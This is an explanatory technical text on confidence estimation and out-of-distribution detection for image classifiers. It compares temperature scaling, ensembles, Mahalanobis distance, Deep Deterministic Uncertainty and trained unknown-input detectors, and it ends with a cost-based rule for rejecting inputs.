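Temperature scaling and ensembles address different parts of the problem, so combining them should work better than using either alone. Li and Hoiem tested this in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, using inputs that differ from the training data but still belong to one of the classifier's classes. They trained a gender classifier on faces aged 18 to 59 and tested it on younger and older people. They trained a cat-and-dog classifier on some breeds and tested it on others. They also trained a classifier for mammals, birds, fishes and herptiles (reptiles and amphibians) on some kinds of animal and tested it on others.

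The table gives the log loss on the unfamiliar images, the average of $-\ln p$ for the correct label. Lower is better.

| Method | Other ages | Other breeds | Other kinds of animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.542 | 0.423 | 1.128 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.400 | 0.295 | 0.866 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.455 | 0.286 | 0.930 |
| Ensemble of ten, temperature scaling | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.772 |

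The combination did best every time but was still far from solving the problem, since an uncorrected single network had a log loss of only 0.083, 0.053 and 0.326 on familiar images.

Li and Hoiem also tested a version of MC-dropout that used a dropout rate of 0.2 near the end of the network and estimated the noise in the data. With temperature scaling, it reduced the log loss on unfamiliar images by 26, 26 and 24 percent. Temperature scaling alone reduced it by 26, 30 and 23 percent, so the dropout passes added almost nothing to the reduction.

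A temperature fitted to familiar images was too low for the unfamiliar ones. Li and Hoiem therefore tried a temperature that rises with a novelty score:

$$T(x) = T_0 + T_1 \cdot \text{novelty}(x)$$

They chose $T_0$ and $T_1$ on held-out familiar images, and $T_1$ usually came out as zero because the novelty score didn't help on those images. When they deliberately broke their own rules and chose the constants on a mix that included unfamiliar faces, the method achieved a log loss of 0.297, better than the 0.313 of an ensemble tuned on the same mix. The formula could therefore work, but familiar images did not contain the information needed to set its constants. They advise collecting a small validation set from a different source than the training data.

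Li and Hoiem also tried to avoid running ten networks by using distillation, which trains a single network to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had suggested this for systems with limited memory. The single network did not consistently beat plain temperature scaling, even when Li and Hoiem added unlabelled images from other sources to its training.

These results support using calibrated ensembles when inputs belong to known classes but look unfamiliar, such as a dog of a new breed, which the classifier can still label correctly. Li and Hoiem explicitly exclude inputs from unseen classes, such as a pizza shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. A letter shown to a digit classifier is the same kind of input.

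### Distance from the training features

The methods so far use only the class probabilities. Another option is to test whether the network's features, the activations in its last hidden layer, resemble those of known images. The Mahalanobis distance is a common way to do this.

1. Run the training images through the trained network and record the feature vector $z$ of each.
2. Compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$.
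3. Estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the deviations of all training images from the means of their own classes.
4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to each class mean and keep the smallest:

$$d(z) = \min_c \; (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

5. Reject the input if $d(z)$ exceeds a cutoff, for example one that accepts 95 percent of held-out images from known classes.

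The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ expresses each deviation relative to the normal spread. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds 1 to the squared distance for the first feature and 100 for the second.

An input's features can be far from all the training features and still produce a near-certain prediction. In the original digit classifier, the features were the activations of the 200 units in the last hidden layer, and the ten class scores were linear functions of them. Softmax depends only on the nine independent differences between these scores, so the features can move in at least 191 independent directions without changing any class probability. Training does not make the network respond to such movement, but the distance score can detect it.

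Suppose the margin between a 3 and a 7 equals feature 1 and does not depend on feature 2. Typical 3s have values of about 5 and 1 for these features, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A letter with values of 5 and 11 gets the same probability of being a 3, 0.993, although it is ten standard deviations from the nearest digits. Dropout in this layer would not help either, because the predictions would vary no more between passes for the letter than for a 3.

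The opposite failure is feature collapse, in which the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. The distance is then small, and no cutoff can separate the two.

### Feature density

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, tries to prevent feature collapse during training. They want distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

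$$K_L \, d_I(x_1, x_2) \le d_F\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \le K_U \, d_I(x_1, x_2)$$

Here $f$ maps an input to its features, $d_I$ and $d_F$ are the distances between inputs and between features, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The lower bound stops different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from changing the features too much.

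To encourage this, they use a network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that less information is lost. They also apply spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can increase the differences between its inputs. Neither guarantees that the features keep every difference a person would care about.

After training, they fit a normal distribution to the features of each class, this time with a separate covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ for each. The density of a new feature vector is

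$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c \, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$. If the density is low, the system should not trust the prediction. If it is high, the user can rely on the softmax probabilities, and high entropy then indicates an ambiguous image. The density and the softmax layer have separate jobs because, as Mukhoti and colleagues show, the distributions that best describe the features don't generally give the best class probabilities.

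With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and house numbers as the unseen ones, DDU raised the AUROC from 0.944 for an ordinary network to 0.979, about the same as an ensemble of five. DDU needs one training run and one pass per image. However, it stores a separate covariance matrix for every class, which takes a lot of memory when there are many classes and features. With 200 features and ten classes, the matrices contain about 200,000 distinct numbers, fewer than the digit classifier's weights. With 1,000 classes and the 2,048 features of a standard ResNet-50, they contain about 2.1 billion. The Mahalanobis method avoids this by using one matrix for all classes.

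DDU did much worse on harder cases. Mukhoti and colleagues tested it with ImageNet as the known classes and ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set of photographs from other classes. With a ResNet-50, its AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for ordinary softmax entropy and 0.55 for the mutual information of three networks. A random ranking would score 0.5. With VGG-16, an architecture without residual connections, DDU reached only 0.52.

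In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, DDU was almost as good as the ensemble on the near classes of CIFAR-10 but far worse than an ordinary network on those of ImageNet. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, too few to determine how 2,048 features vary together. This cannot fully explain the poor result, because DDU still did better than softmax entropy in the experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues, which had the same shortage. The near classes were also chosen to resemble known ones, so their features may well fall in regions where the training features are dense.

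A distance score can fail on easier images too. Ray measured an average AUROC of 0.679 for the Mahalanobis distance, well below the 0.867 for plain confidence. A score based on the angle to nearby training features reached 0.897, so the features contained useful information that the fitted normal distributions missed. The study has a single author and its ordinary network was unusually weak, but its results, like those of the cough study, suggest that a feature distance can carry a useful signal and still need careful fitting.

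### Learning from examples of unknown inputs

If a system can't learn what to reject from the known classes alone, the developer can add training examples from outside those classes. The developer can use them to train the classifier with an extra "none of these" label, or to train a separate detector and combine its output with the classifier's.

Phan did the latter with MC-dropout. Let $v(x)$ be the detector's estimate that input $x$ belongs to no known class. The combined probabilities are

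$$P(\text{unknown} \mid x) = v(x), \qquad P(k \mid x) = \big(1 - v(x)\big)\, \bar p_k$$

If the dropout passes give a 3 a probability of 0.99 but the detector gives "unknown" a probability of 0.6, the combined probability of a 3 is only 0.40. The detector can therefore lower confidence even when all the passes agree on a wrong label. But if the detector's estimate is only 0.05, the combined probability of a 3 is still 0.94.

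The detector learned from 4,000 labelled NotMNIST letters, using features from a network trained to reconstruct digits and letters. When Phan tested the system on 10,000 pictures of clothing, it labelled about 70 percent of them "unknown" and the rest as digits, some with a probability above 0.8 and in one example 0.91. Near-certain errors had therefore become less extreme but had not disappeared.

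The system also labelled only 91 percent of the real digits correctly, which is low for this easy dataset. Phan does not report the accuracy without the detector, so it is unclear how many digits the detector wrongly rejected. The published figures imply that 70 to 76 percent of the accepted predictions would be correct on an equal mix of digits and clothing.

Dropout passes made almost no difference to the share of clothing that the system flagged as unknown, because that depended on the detector. They did raise the entropy on the clothing that the detector missed, so combining the two methods was still worthwhile.

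Training examples of unknown inputs work best when they come from the same source as the real unknowns, but a developer usually doesn't know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Letters, for instance, are poor examples of unfamiliar clothing. In the skin-disease study by Roy and colleagues, the training examples were other rare conditions, a realistic choice for a clinic.

Even training on examples of the same kind as the unseen inputs may add little. Ray trained a small network to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from a mix of house numbers and random noise, using the Mahalanobis distance, the similarity to the nearest class mean and the softmax entropy as inputs. Versions trained with house numbers separated other house numbers from CIFAR-10 with AUROCs between 0.899 and 0.937. A version trained with noise but no house numbers reached 0.922. These results, from one training run per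 version, do not support Ray's claim that the house numbers are crucial.

### A rejection rule with two scores

An ambiguous digit and a letter are both good reasons to ask a person, but a system can use a separate score to detect each. An ambiguous digit has typical features but an uncertain label, whereas a letter that MC-dropout labels with near certainty can be detected only by its unusual features. The system can estimate the two risks separately and combine them according to how serious each mistake would be.

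Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the predicted label is wrong if the input belongs to a known class. For a calibrated classifier, this is one minus the confidence. Let $v(x)$ again be the probability that the input belongs to an unseen class, and let $c_e$, $c_u$ and $c_r$ be the costs of a wrong label on a known class, an answer on an unseen class, and a question to a person. The expected cost of answering is $(1-v)\,e\,c_e + v\,c_u$, so the system should reject the input when

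$$\big(1 - v(x)\big)\, e(x)\, c_e + v(x)\, c_u > c_r$$

In the next table, a question costs 1, a misread digit 10 and an answer on a letter 50.

| Input | $e$ | $v$ | Expected cost of answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.06 | Answer |
| Stroke that could be a 1 or a 7 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 4.05 | Reject |
| Letter with a certain prediction and unusual features | 0.001 | 0.6 | 30 | Reject |
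| Slightly unclear digit in unusual handwriting | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.09 | Reject |
| Letter with the features of a clear digit | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.06 | Answer |

The fourth row shows the benefit of adding the two risks. Each risk alone is about 0.6 or less, so two separate cutoffs at 1 would accept the image. In the last row, both scores are wrong, so the decision is also wrong.

The hard part in practice is estimating $v(x)$. Let $f_k(x)$ and $f_u(x)$ be the densities of inputs from known and unseen classes, and let $q$ be the share of inputs from unseen classes. Bayes' rule gives

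$$\frac{v(x)}{1 - v(x)} = \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{f_u(x)}{f_k(x)}$$

A density method such as DDU estimates only a feature-based version of $f_k$. Treating low density as proof of an unseen class assumes that $f_u$ is about the same everywhere. The method then rejects a 7 written in a rare way and accepts a letter whose features fall among those of the digits.

As with a confidence threshold, a cutoff chosen for one value of $q$ may not suit another. If the share of letters rises from 1 to 20 percent, the odds that an image is a letter become about 25 times as high.

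Li and colleagues argue that OOD detection methods answer the wrong questions. Their objection to uncertainty scores also applies to feature distances, because the classifier learned its features only to tell the known classes apart. They extend the objection to training with outliers and to methods that combine the two scores, so they would not accept the combination as a full solution.

Their argument rules out a guarantee but not useful gains, and several of the methods above did rank unseen classes better than MC-dropout did. The argument is most convincing when the features no longer distinguish a letter from a digit, because any score computed from those features must then treat the two alike. In that case, the developer needs a detector that works from the image itself or from other information, such as where on the form the character appears.
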